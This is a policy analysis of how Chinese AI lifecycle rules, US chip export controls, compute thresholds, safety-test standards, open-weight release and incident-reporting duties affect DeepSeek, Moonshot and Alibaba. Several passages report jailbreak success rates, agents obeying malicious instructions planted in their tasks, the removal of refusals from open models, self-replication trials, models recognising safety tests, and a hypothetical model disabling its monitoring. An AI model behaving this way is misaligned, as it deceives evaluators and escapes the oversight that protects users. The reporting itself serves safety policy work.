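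Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology. In May the NDRC's Li Chao said the commission was guiding Chinese models to adapt to Chinese chips, Xu reported. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. That month the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

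Any promise to secure the supply of computing power is therefore subject, at least for now, to the government's preference for a Chinese supply. This could be a disadvantage for developers. By the makers' figures, Nvidia's H200 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 8-bit numbers often used in AI, and Huawei's new Ascend 950DT about half as many. Developers also have to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's chips. In the long run, a reliable domestic supply might still be worth more to them than access to Nvidia's chips that either government can cut off within weeks.

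### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba was among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to the chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

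Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying controlled chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. Operators that already provided this much computing power must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

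"Significant" means more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the limit with roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which each score about the same as an H200. A cluster of that size would score almost three times the limit.

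The limit slows training but does not prevent it. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours in all, which 760 similar chips could supply in five months. A model that needed three times as much would take well over a year and would probably be outdated on release. Spreading the work over several data centres would not necessarily avoid the limit, because the rule counts sites together if they are linked to work as one.

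BIS has also suspended until 10 January 2027 a restriction that would extend export controls on blacklisted companies to many of their affiliates (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). China's lifecycle rules could not change any of these American controls, but they could make domestic computing capacity easier to get, which matters most to a company that has been renting abroad.

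### What the three companies own and rent

Alibaba's capital spending on computing rose 75 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to CCTV. The US government has approved Alibaba to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Alibaba can also use chips from its subsidiary T-Head, which sells to other customers, including the state-owned carrier China Unicom. A law that favoured Chinese chips could therefore raise Alibaba's costs as a user of Nvidia hardware but bring T-Head more customers.

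Regulators could also impose duties on Alibaba's cloud business as a supplier, though no NDRC official is known to have proposed this. They might set security requirements for its data centres, or make it check who its customers are and report very large training runs. The US Commerce Department proposed something similar for American cloud companies' foreign customers in January 2024. In China, such reports would let regulators learn about a model while its developer was still training it, which the present filing system does not. They would also have Alibaba reporting on companies that compete with Qwen.

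DeepSeek may go from owning a modest amount of computing power to owning a huge amount. Its parent fund, High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American controls began. DeepSeek now plans to build its own one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company will install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there.

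Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make, as The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) points out. Even at full size, the cluster would have only about a seventh of the peak speed of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. But the plan closely matches official policy because it would use Chinese chips at a site in one of the eight hubs. Envision Group opened another very large site in Ulanqab in August, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) attributes the city's appeal to cheap land and electricity and a cool climate.

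If DeepSeek goes ahead, rules on energy, location and data centre security will apply to it directly, as they do to Alibaba. A requirement to use Chinese chips would pose little risk to it, but production problems at a single manufacturer could delay its next model.

Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power, would gain the most from a law that guaranteed smaller developers access to capacity. It is also the most vulnerable to a shortage, since large owners of computing power can serve their own models first. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot may help the company get capacity, but it also ties Moonshot to a competitor. If Moonshot rents any large clusters abroad, the American rule could force it to move that work by February.

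### Calculating a training threshold

A threshold would work quite differently from rules on supply or construction, because it would regulate the model and not the data centre. Regulators can estimate the computation needed to train a model from two numbers that developers often publish:

Training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make a prediction for each token and about four more to work out how to improve it. Only active parameters count because all the large models discussed here use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

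The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it could pose "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that amount. The table repeats the calculation for later models whose developers published both numbers.

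| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
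| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | More than 9.4 × 10²⁴ |

All five models are below the EU threshold by this formula, but 6 percent more computation would put V4-Pro over it. The formula covers only the main stage of training. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the computation used to produce synthetic data, so V4-Pro could well be over the threshold. The total for Kimi K2.5 also depends on what a regulator counts. Moonshot made it by training K2 further, and its total would be about half as large if the regulator left out K2's original training.

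Outsiders cannot calculate the training compute of every model. Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not say how many parameters were active for each token. If the number was more than about 46 billion, the model crossed the European threshold. Newer models, including Moonshot's K3, may have crossed it too.

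No Chinese rule in force sets such a threshold. The 2024 scholars' draft uses computing power as one criterion but specifies no level. The closest to an official proposal is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. The framework, which is not binding, suggests registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" and requiring protection throughout their life cycle. It doesn't give a number either.

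Coverage would depend almost entirely on the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have covered every model in the table. California's AI law uses 10²⁶, which would have covered none of them and would not affect the three companies until they had far more computing power. Ranking the models by total parameters instead would change their order, because K2 has about 50% more parameters than V3 but took slightly less computation to train.

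### Why training computation is a poor guide to danger

The case for a computing threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate how much computing power a model will need before training begins, so it knows early which rules will apply. Regulators can check that figure against the number of chips and the length of the run, and small companies and universities can ignore the rules. Tests of a model's abilities don't offer all these advantages, because they come later and a developer may choose easy ones.

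Training computation is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most of the benchmarks it tried, with less than a tenth of the computation. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have put extra duties on Meta but not on DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's model was at least as capable. American limits on chips give Chinese developers an especially strong reason to train efficiently, so a threshold taken from foreign rules would probably miss more of the capable models in China than it does elsewhere.

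Later training can also greatly improve a model with very little computation. DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of what V3 had needed, to turn V3's base model into R1, which was far better at mathematics and programming. Distillation makes a model's computation figure even more misleading, because the developer benefits from the computation used to train a stronger model but would not normally count it.

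A threshold based on training computation also leaves out the computation used to run the model. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion for V3. A 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10¹³ operations, and 50,000 tokens of step-by-step reasoning take a hundred times as many. The longer method often lets reasoning models solve problems that they fail with the shorter one, but the training figure is the same in both cases. With an open model, the person who decides how much computation to use may be someone the developer doesn't know, running the model on a rented cluster.

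A threshold could still help regulators choose which models to test, as long as small models with dangerous abilities were also tested. But it would need frequent revision. If DeepSeek's planned cluster ran at a fifth of its peak speed and did nothing else, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than four days.

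## Safety testing and the release of open models

A computing threshold could help regulators choose which models to examine, but they would still have to decide what to test for. The tests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba face now mainly check whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable in China, and reveal little about whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. A lifecycle standard could add tests for those dangers, but their timing would matter a great deal for these three companies, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

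### The test for model answers

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, includes the written test and also covers training data. A company preparing to file a chatbot builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. It then tests the model on a random sample from each bank.

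| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90 percent of answers clean in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 percent |

The third question bank prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. It must include at least 20 questions on each listed subject, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. In its introduction to the standard's 2024 predecessor, CSET described guidance on questions about Chinese politics and history as specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

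Suppose Alibaba tests a new Qwen model. Human reviewers find 70 bad answers in their sample of 1,000, and the software finds 90 in its own. Both results pass because the limit is 100. The model also passes the test of questions it should refuse, refusing 286 of 300, one more than the minimum. But it fails the test of questions it should answer, because it refuses 18 of 300 and the limit is 15. Alibaba now has to reduce these wrongful refusals, but if the change also removes two or more correct refusals, the model will fail the other test.

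The pass marks apply to all the risks together, so a model can pass despite failing completely on one. A bank of 2,000 questions might include 50 on terrorism and extremism, the minimum for that risk, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 badly would still score 97.5 percent if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 of the 500 questions in its bank covered this risk, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model can fail to refuse 15 and still pass. Separate pass marks for the most serious risks would fix this without a new kind of test.

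The test measures what the model itself produces, before any added filter removes or changes the answer. This suits open models well, because it is what people get when they download the weights. But the instructions for building the question banks do not require testers to use jailbreaks, the tricks users rely on to get around a model's refusals.

### Dangers the test leaves out

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services such as medicine and finance.

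The test would catch some dangerous answers, since instructions for making a bomb could count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But it doesn't measure what a model is able to do, so a model that refuses to write malicious software passes even if it would be good at writing it. Specialists usually measure hacking ability by giving a model tools, time and a practice network to attack, which the standard doesn't require. None of the 31 risks covers a model that deceives its testers, copies itself to another machine or resists being shut down.

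The standard requires companies to check their code for vulnerabilities, inspect models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and separate the systems used for training from those that serve the public. These security precautions make it harder to tamper with a model, but they don't measure how much harm someone could do with it.

A safety benchmark now in preparation may not change this much. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to help build the benchmark. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. According to the centre's notice, the tests will address 31 risks in five categories. The centre helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, which also lists 31 risks in five categories,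 so the two lists are very probably the same.

The benchmark could still improve how companies test for those risks. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many varied inputs to see what makes it fail. It will also cover jailbreaks, the most obvious omission from the current question banks. The centre said existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a standard testing platform.

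Officials have described the more extreme dangers in other documents. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework warned in 2024 that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. It also discussed the risk of people using AI to help with cyberattacks or nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles and gave more attention to the risks of open models.

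The framework has no question bank, pass mark or level of ability at which a developer must stop, so DeepSeek could not tell from it which test to run. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered plans to bring frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced models, into technical standards. If the lifecycle standards turn the framework's warnings into tests with pass marks, Chinese developers will face tests of a kind they do not face today.

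### What the companies promise and publish

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with close links to MIIT, announced that 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed a set of safety commitments. The signatories promised to test models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and study frontier risks. The commitments set no numerical limits, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. An international set of commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024, goes further by having developers define the risks they would consider intolerable. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among its first 16 signatories.

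All three companies have published some safety results, though not consistently. In the safety tests in Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, the model resisted about 98 percent of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only about 65 percent when the tester worked up to the harmful request over several messages.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published detailed safety results that September, with its paper in *Nature*. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably better with DeepSeek's filtering system added. By then people had been downloading R1 without that system for eight months.

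In 2024 Alibaba reported how often Qwen2 gave harmful answers in four areas. The rate was close to zero for illegal activities and about 23 percent for pornography, much like GPT-4's. The main technical report on Qwen3, published in May 2025, had no comparable results. Later that year Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Qwen3Guard is useful to businesses that run Qwen, but nobody who downloads Qwen has to use it.

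### What outsiders have found

Outside evaluations have produced worse results, mainly because they include jailbreaks. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and all 50 worked. Meta's open Llama 3.1 model failed on 96 percent, so the weakness was not limited to Chinese developers.

That September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an updated R1. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. AI agents built on R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks by testers. The center belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, which is a reason for caution about how it chose and presented its tests.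 It also ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so the results do not reflect the filters on DeepSeek's chatbot, though this is a fair way to test a model that anyone can download.

Chinese researchers have studied loss of control. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had made a working copy of itself in 90 percent of trials. In a larger study in March 2025, the team found this ability in 11 of 32 AI systems. The models were following instructions on computers that the researchers controlled, which is far easier than escaping from a guarded data centre, but the study shows that Chinese experts can design such tests. The drafters of GB/T 45654-2025 apparently had access to this expertise, though self-replication is not on their list. The standard names Fudan among the organisations that drafted it, and two of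 its individual drafters, Yang Min and Pan Xudong, have the same names as members of the Fudan team.

Newer models can sometimes recognise safety tests, which raises doubts about the tests. The research lab Neo Research found that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising them to doing so nearly as often as American models (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could also tell when it was being evaluated.

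Both headlines go somewhat further than the finding about recognition, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But if a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. The Chinese question banks may be especially easy to recognise, since many of their questions have no plausible purpose except testing. A lifecycle standard could reduce the problem by requiring realistic tasks and letting evaluators read the model's reasoning.

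Most public safety scores still measure refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The two Chinese refusal tests have the same aim. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when faced with common jailbreaks. A Chinese regulator could fairly easily add a similar jailbreak test to the filing procedure, but it would not measure dangerous abilities either.

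### Nine results at launch, out of 857 models

The most widely reported criticism of Chinese developers' openness about safety comes from SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm. It reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings as reported by Reuters.

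SemiAnalysis matched a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of the 857 releases, or 3.6 percent. Only nine releases, about 1 percent of the total, had such a result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. For the other 13, the companies had presumably published something about safety, but no result that fitted a specific model.

The percentages depend heavily on how SemiAnalysis counted. A tiny variant appears to count as much as a flagship model, and Alibaba releases its models in many sizes. A family of eight models with safety results for only the largest would score 12.5 percent, although users could learn a good deal about the whole family from those results. The count also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few companies anywhere published such tests. The 3.6 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often Chinese companies publish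 results for their leading models. It is harder to attribute the low number of results at launch, nine, to the counting method, because nine large developers must have released several times that many important models since 2021. As reported, though, the figures combine all nine companies and include no American ones, so they cannot be used to rank DeepSeek against Alibaba or to show that American developers do better.

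The companies' best defence is that they test their models but don't publish the results, which China Economic Review's summary acknowledges is possible. All three have filed chatbots, so each must have submitted a security assessment. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes visits to Alibaba and other large companies by a committee of the World Internet Conference, a body that the Chinese state founded. The committee reported that the companies evaluate safety internally and carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is weak evidence because the article is openly hostile to Chinese regulation, takes its facts from a body close to the government, and mentions neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot.

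Even so, the defence is convincing for the content of a chatbot's answers, which the companies had to test before filing, but much less so for hacking, weapons or loss of control, which the filing procedure does not require them to test. Confidential results also do not help outsiders who run the models themselves. A hospital in Brazil that downloads Qwen, for example, cannot read Alibaba's submission to the CAC. If Wang's call for companies to disclose risks became a duty to publish test results with each set of weights, it would probably change the three companies' practices more than another round of confidential testing.

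### Why open weights are the hardest case

Chinese models accounted for 17.1 percent of open-model downloads worldwide over the past year, compared with 15.8 percent for American models. Phoenix takes these figures from research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models.

The duty to correct a model under the Interim Measures has little effect on copies running on other people's computers. If DeepSeek discovered that one of its models gave reliable instructions for disabling a power grid, it could replace the model in its own chatbot overnight. It could also publish corrected weights and ask everyone to delete the old ones, but the old copies would still work, and DeepSeek would not know who had them.

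People can also modify an open model after downloading it. In 2024, researchers led by Andy Arditi examined 13 open chat models, including several from the Qwen family, and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they removed that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but kept nearly all their other abilities. A person with modest technical skill can do this without retraining the model.

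In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 trained to answer questions that DeepSeek's original avoided, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Many users would consider this an improvement, but others can remove an open model's refusals about explosives in the same way. DeepSeek acknowledged in its *Nature* paper that further training could undo a public model's safety protections. A pass in the Chinese refusal test is therefore no longer reliable once someone modifies the model.

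### Where a rule could act

A rule that took effect before training could keep the most dangerous material out of a model. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of several small models. The models remained poor at the subject even after the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. Unlike a filter on a website, this protection stays with the weights when others copy them.

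A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, however, and the team worked with models far smaller than Kimi K2. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because programmers use much of the same knowledge to write and repair software. Removing it would make models worse at programming, which DeepSeek and Moonshot are unlikely to accept. For biology, though, the existing training-data standards could include a limit on dangerous material.

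The best time to test an open model is between training and publication, when the developer has a finished model and nobody else has a copy. The test would have to account for what others might do to the model later. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, for example, it trained the largest one to be as useful as possible for biological threats and hacking, then measured how dangerous it had become. The modified version was still less capable in these areas than a closed model OpenAI already offered, so the company published the weights.

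A Chinese rule could require the same procedure and set a test result at which the company must keep the model's weights private. The company could still offer the model through a chatbot or programming interface, where it can monitor users and make corrections. Choosing the limit would be hard, because a model that finds software flaws helps people repair software as well as attack it.

Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argued in August that China already has a way to hold back an advanced model. The closest mechanism in the current rules is the filing procedure, which covers public services but would have to be extended to cover the uploading of weights, the step that matters most for an open model.

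The hacking ability of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarmed the US government in 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a prediction by Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year. It also cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

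A developer cannot restrict published weights to Chinese users, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. A limit on foreign access would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the models it covered. Alibaba could adapt fairly easily, since it already keeps some of its best models closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot would lose more, because they have built their international reputations largely on open releases. The limit would also reverse the government's own policy of supporting open models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but that it was not guaranteed to continue.

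Regulators could also require websites that host models to check for a test report before accepting an upload, and to remove a model if a serious danger emerged later. In China the obvious target is ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, so Alibaba would be checking its competitors' models as well as its own. Hugging Face has no such duty to Chinese regulators, and neither do people who share files directly. Removal would slow the spread of a dangerous model, which could be worthwhile in the first days, but it would not delete copies people had already saved.

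Officials can last intervene when a company puts a downloaded model into use. They can use filing and registration to require filters, monitoring and corrections from any business that runs a public chatbot in China. GB/T 45654-2025 extends this approach to models that run on a phone or other device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, screen its answers for forbidden keywords, keep safety logs and send security fixes when the device goes online. A phone maker that installs Qwen can do all this, but a person who downloads Qwen to a laptop has no provider to do it for them.

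Rules for deployers work best with very large models. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least eight Nvidia H200 chips. Relatively few organisations have such equipment, and many of them rent it from cloud companies that regulators can identify. Alibaba's smaller models run on ordinary computers, where regulators are unlikely to notice them. Chinese rules for deployers do little about foreign businesses that run models of either size outside China.

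### Exemptions for open models

Chinese legal scholars have generally wanted to protect open development. In April 2024 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences team published a second version of its draft AI law. Under this version, someone who shared pieces of code for AI development free of charge would not be liable for harm if they clearly explained what the code did and its risks. A developer that published a whole AI system free of charge could have its liability reduced or removed, but only if it proved that it had a compliance system meeting national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

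Under such a law, recommended lifecycle standards could become almost compulsory for DeepSeek, since following them would be its main protection if someone misused its weights. Because the system must be free, DeepSeek could claim this protection for weights it gives away but probably not for access it sells. The draft would affect who pays after an accident but would not decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

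The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A similar limited exemption would suit China's lifecycle rules. Alibaba could release most of its many small models with little paperwork, while the strongest models from all three companies would go through tests for dangerous abilities before release. If those were exempt too, a developer could release a dangerous model without testing it, and it can't stop an open model from spreading after release.

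## Public services, incidents and security flaws

When DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba offers a model as a public service, the company has duties for as long as people use the service. Binding rules already cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, but the government has mostly issued guidance for agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. If something goes wrong, the companies have to follow reporting rules that regulators wrote for ordinary networks and software. Those rules are poorly suited to AI accidents, so Wang's call for more disclosure could make a real difference in such cases.

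### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling rules, which the CAC and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Services must use two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" beside a chatbot's answer. The height of the lettering on a picture must be at least 5 percent of the length of the picture's shortest side. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". An implicit label is a record in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

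Platforms that distribute content must look for implicit labels and warn viewers when they find one. Alibaba has to label what its Qwen app generates and check what people upload to its video site, Youku. DeepSeek and Moonshot mainly have to label their own output. For Moonshot, this includes the slides and documents that Kimi produces, since the label must be in the exported file as well as on the screen.

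The CAC has enforced these requirements. On 25 November 2025 it acted against apps that had left labels out of exported files, omitted the metadata or failed to check uploads for it, according to Bird & Bird. It summoned the companies, set deadlines for corrections and had apps removed from app stores.

There is little evidence yet of how well labels work. In a survey cited by Procuratorate Daily, a team at an unnamed university in western China found that users had become nearly 40 percent more inclined to question content of unknown origin. In one case of cross-border fake news, implicit labels helped the team find the source in 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72. The newspaper also noted that many AI-made videos, posts and livestreams still had no label.

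Labels are also easy to lose. A screenshot of a Kimi answer does not keep the original metadata. A provider may leave off the explicit label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a record for six months. Someone who runs Qwen on a laptop gets no label unless the software adds one. A lifecycle standard could require developers to build a watermark into the model, but anyone able to retrain open weights could probably remove it.

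### Companion chatbots

The CAC's binding rules on companion services, published in draft in December 2025, took effect in July 2026. According to Legal 500, they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or learning assistants. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence, glorify suicide or manipulate users into decisions that harm them. If a user is in extreme distress, the provider must offer support and, where necessary, call the user's emergency contact.

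The draft rules would have allowed minors to use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. The final rules ban virtual companions and virtual relatives for minors, and require a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses any other service of this type.

A provider must send a safety assessment to its provincial CAC office once the service has more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must do the same after a major technical change. Ordinary chatbots have no such clear triggers for an assessment, but a lifecycle standard could extend these triggers to them.

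DeepSeek's app and Kimi are general assistants, so the companion rules probably do not cover their normal functions. The boundary is uncertain because a user can ask either of them to play a romantic partner regularly for months. Taobao's customer service bots are exempt. The rules are more likely to affect Alibaba through Tongyi Xingchen, its platform for creating AI characters, launched in 2023. If another company used the platform to run a companion app, that company would be responsible for the duties to users, and Alibaba would be its technical supporter.

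On 3 November, Wang promised more guidance and intervention to prevent addiction and emotional dependence, and better access to psychological help, China National Radio (央广网) reported in *“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* (2026). The companion rules were already almost four months old, so he may have meant enforcing them more strictly or extending them to general chatbots.

### Agents that act for users

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the main official document on agents, a set of "implementation opinions" that describes what regulators want but is not binding and creates no penalties. It separates decisions that only a user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. The agencies also want technical limits on what agents can do and reliable records of agents' important actions, possibly using blockchain.

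These distinctions matter for the Qwen app, which Alibaba connected in January 2026 to Taobao, the payment app Alipay, and its travel and map services, so that people could order a meal or book a trip through the chatbot. An agent might reasonably compare prices without asking, ask before it pays, and leave password changes to the user. It is harder to decide whether a single approval should cover a month of grocery orders.

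Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the same month, introduced a mode in which the model directs up to 100 sub-agents that can use software tools up to 1,500 times in one task. Nobody could approve each step, so users would have to authorise types of action in advance and rely on good records afterwards. DeepSeek's own app has mainly been a chatbot, but other companies build agents on its models and decide what those agents may do.

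Regulators have also published seven technical documents, the GB/Z 185-2026 series, on how agents from different companies should identify and find one another. The prefix GB/Z marks technical guidance, which carries less weight than even a recommended standard. Legal 500 therefore overstates the documents' force when it concludes that companies must now build permission controls, auditing and traceable decisions into their agents, though doing so is sensible.

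The trial measures on AI ethics reviews, in force since March 2026, require companies to get an outside expert review for highly autonomous decision-making systems in situations that put safety or health at risk. This would probably cover an agent that adjusts patients' medication but not one that orders food.

The May opinions are a likely starting point for lifecycle standards on agents because the NDRC signed them. Regulators could test agents against the three types of decision, for example by checking how often an agent pays for something without the required authorisation. Alibaba would have the most work to do because its agent can already spend people's money.

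### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Wang asked companies to report security incidents on their own initiative, but they already have to report some of them. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to anyone who operates a network in China or provides services through one. They sort incidents into four levels and set reporting deadlines for all but the lowest. An incident rises above the lowest level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan.

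| What happens | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure | The operator | The regulator for its sector and the police | 1 hour |
| Serious incident at another company | The operator | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours |
| Flaw in a network product | The company that makes the product | MIIT | 2 days |
| Illegal content or use of a chatbot | The service provider | The relevant authorities | No fixed number of hours |

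The first two deadlines are short, but an operator can report the basic facts first and add details later. The operator has 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit a full analysis. Parts of Alibaba's cloud business may count as critical infrastructure and so fall under the one-hour limit, but the government does not publish a complete list of critical infrastructure.

A leak at DeepSeek shows how hard it can be to classify an incident. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz made contact. The measures were not yet in force, but today DeepSeek would have to estimate within hours how many people the leak affected. A million log entries could come from far fewer than a million users, so the leak might not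 reach the level at which the four-hour deadline applies.

The measures concern harm to networks, data and the services that depend on them. An AI developer can have a worrying incident without any such harm, for instance if a model tries to disable its monitoring software during a test and fails. Wang's phrase "safety risks" is broad enough to include such near misses. Reporting them would require a longer deadline, because developers often take days to work out why a model behaved as it did. California's AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

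### Software flaws and the Log4j case

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules on software flaws in July 2021, which took effect that September. The maker of a network product must report a flaw to MIIT within two days of learning about it. People who find a flaw generally may not publish it before a fix is available. They also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker.

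Less than three months later, an Alibaba Cloud engineer, Chen Zhaojun, found one of the most serious software flaws in years. It was in Log4j, a free program that other software uses to keep records of its activity. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record a short line of text. On 24 November Chen reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. This is normal in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker and both keep the flaw secret until users can install a fix.

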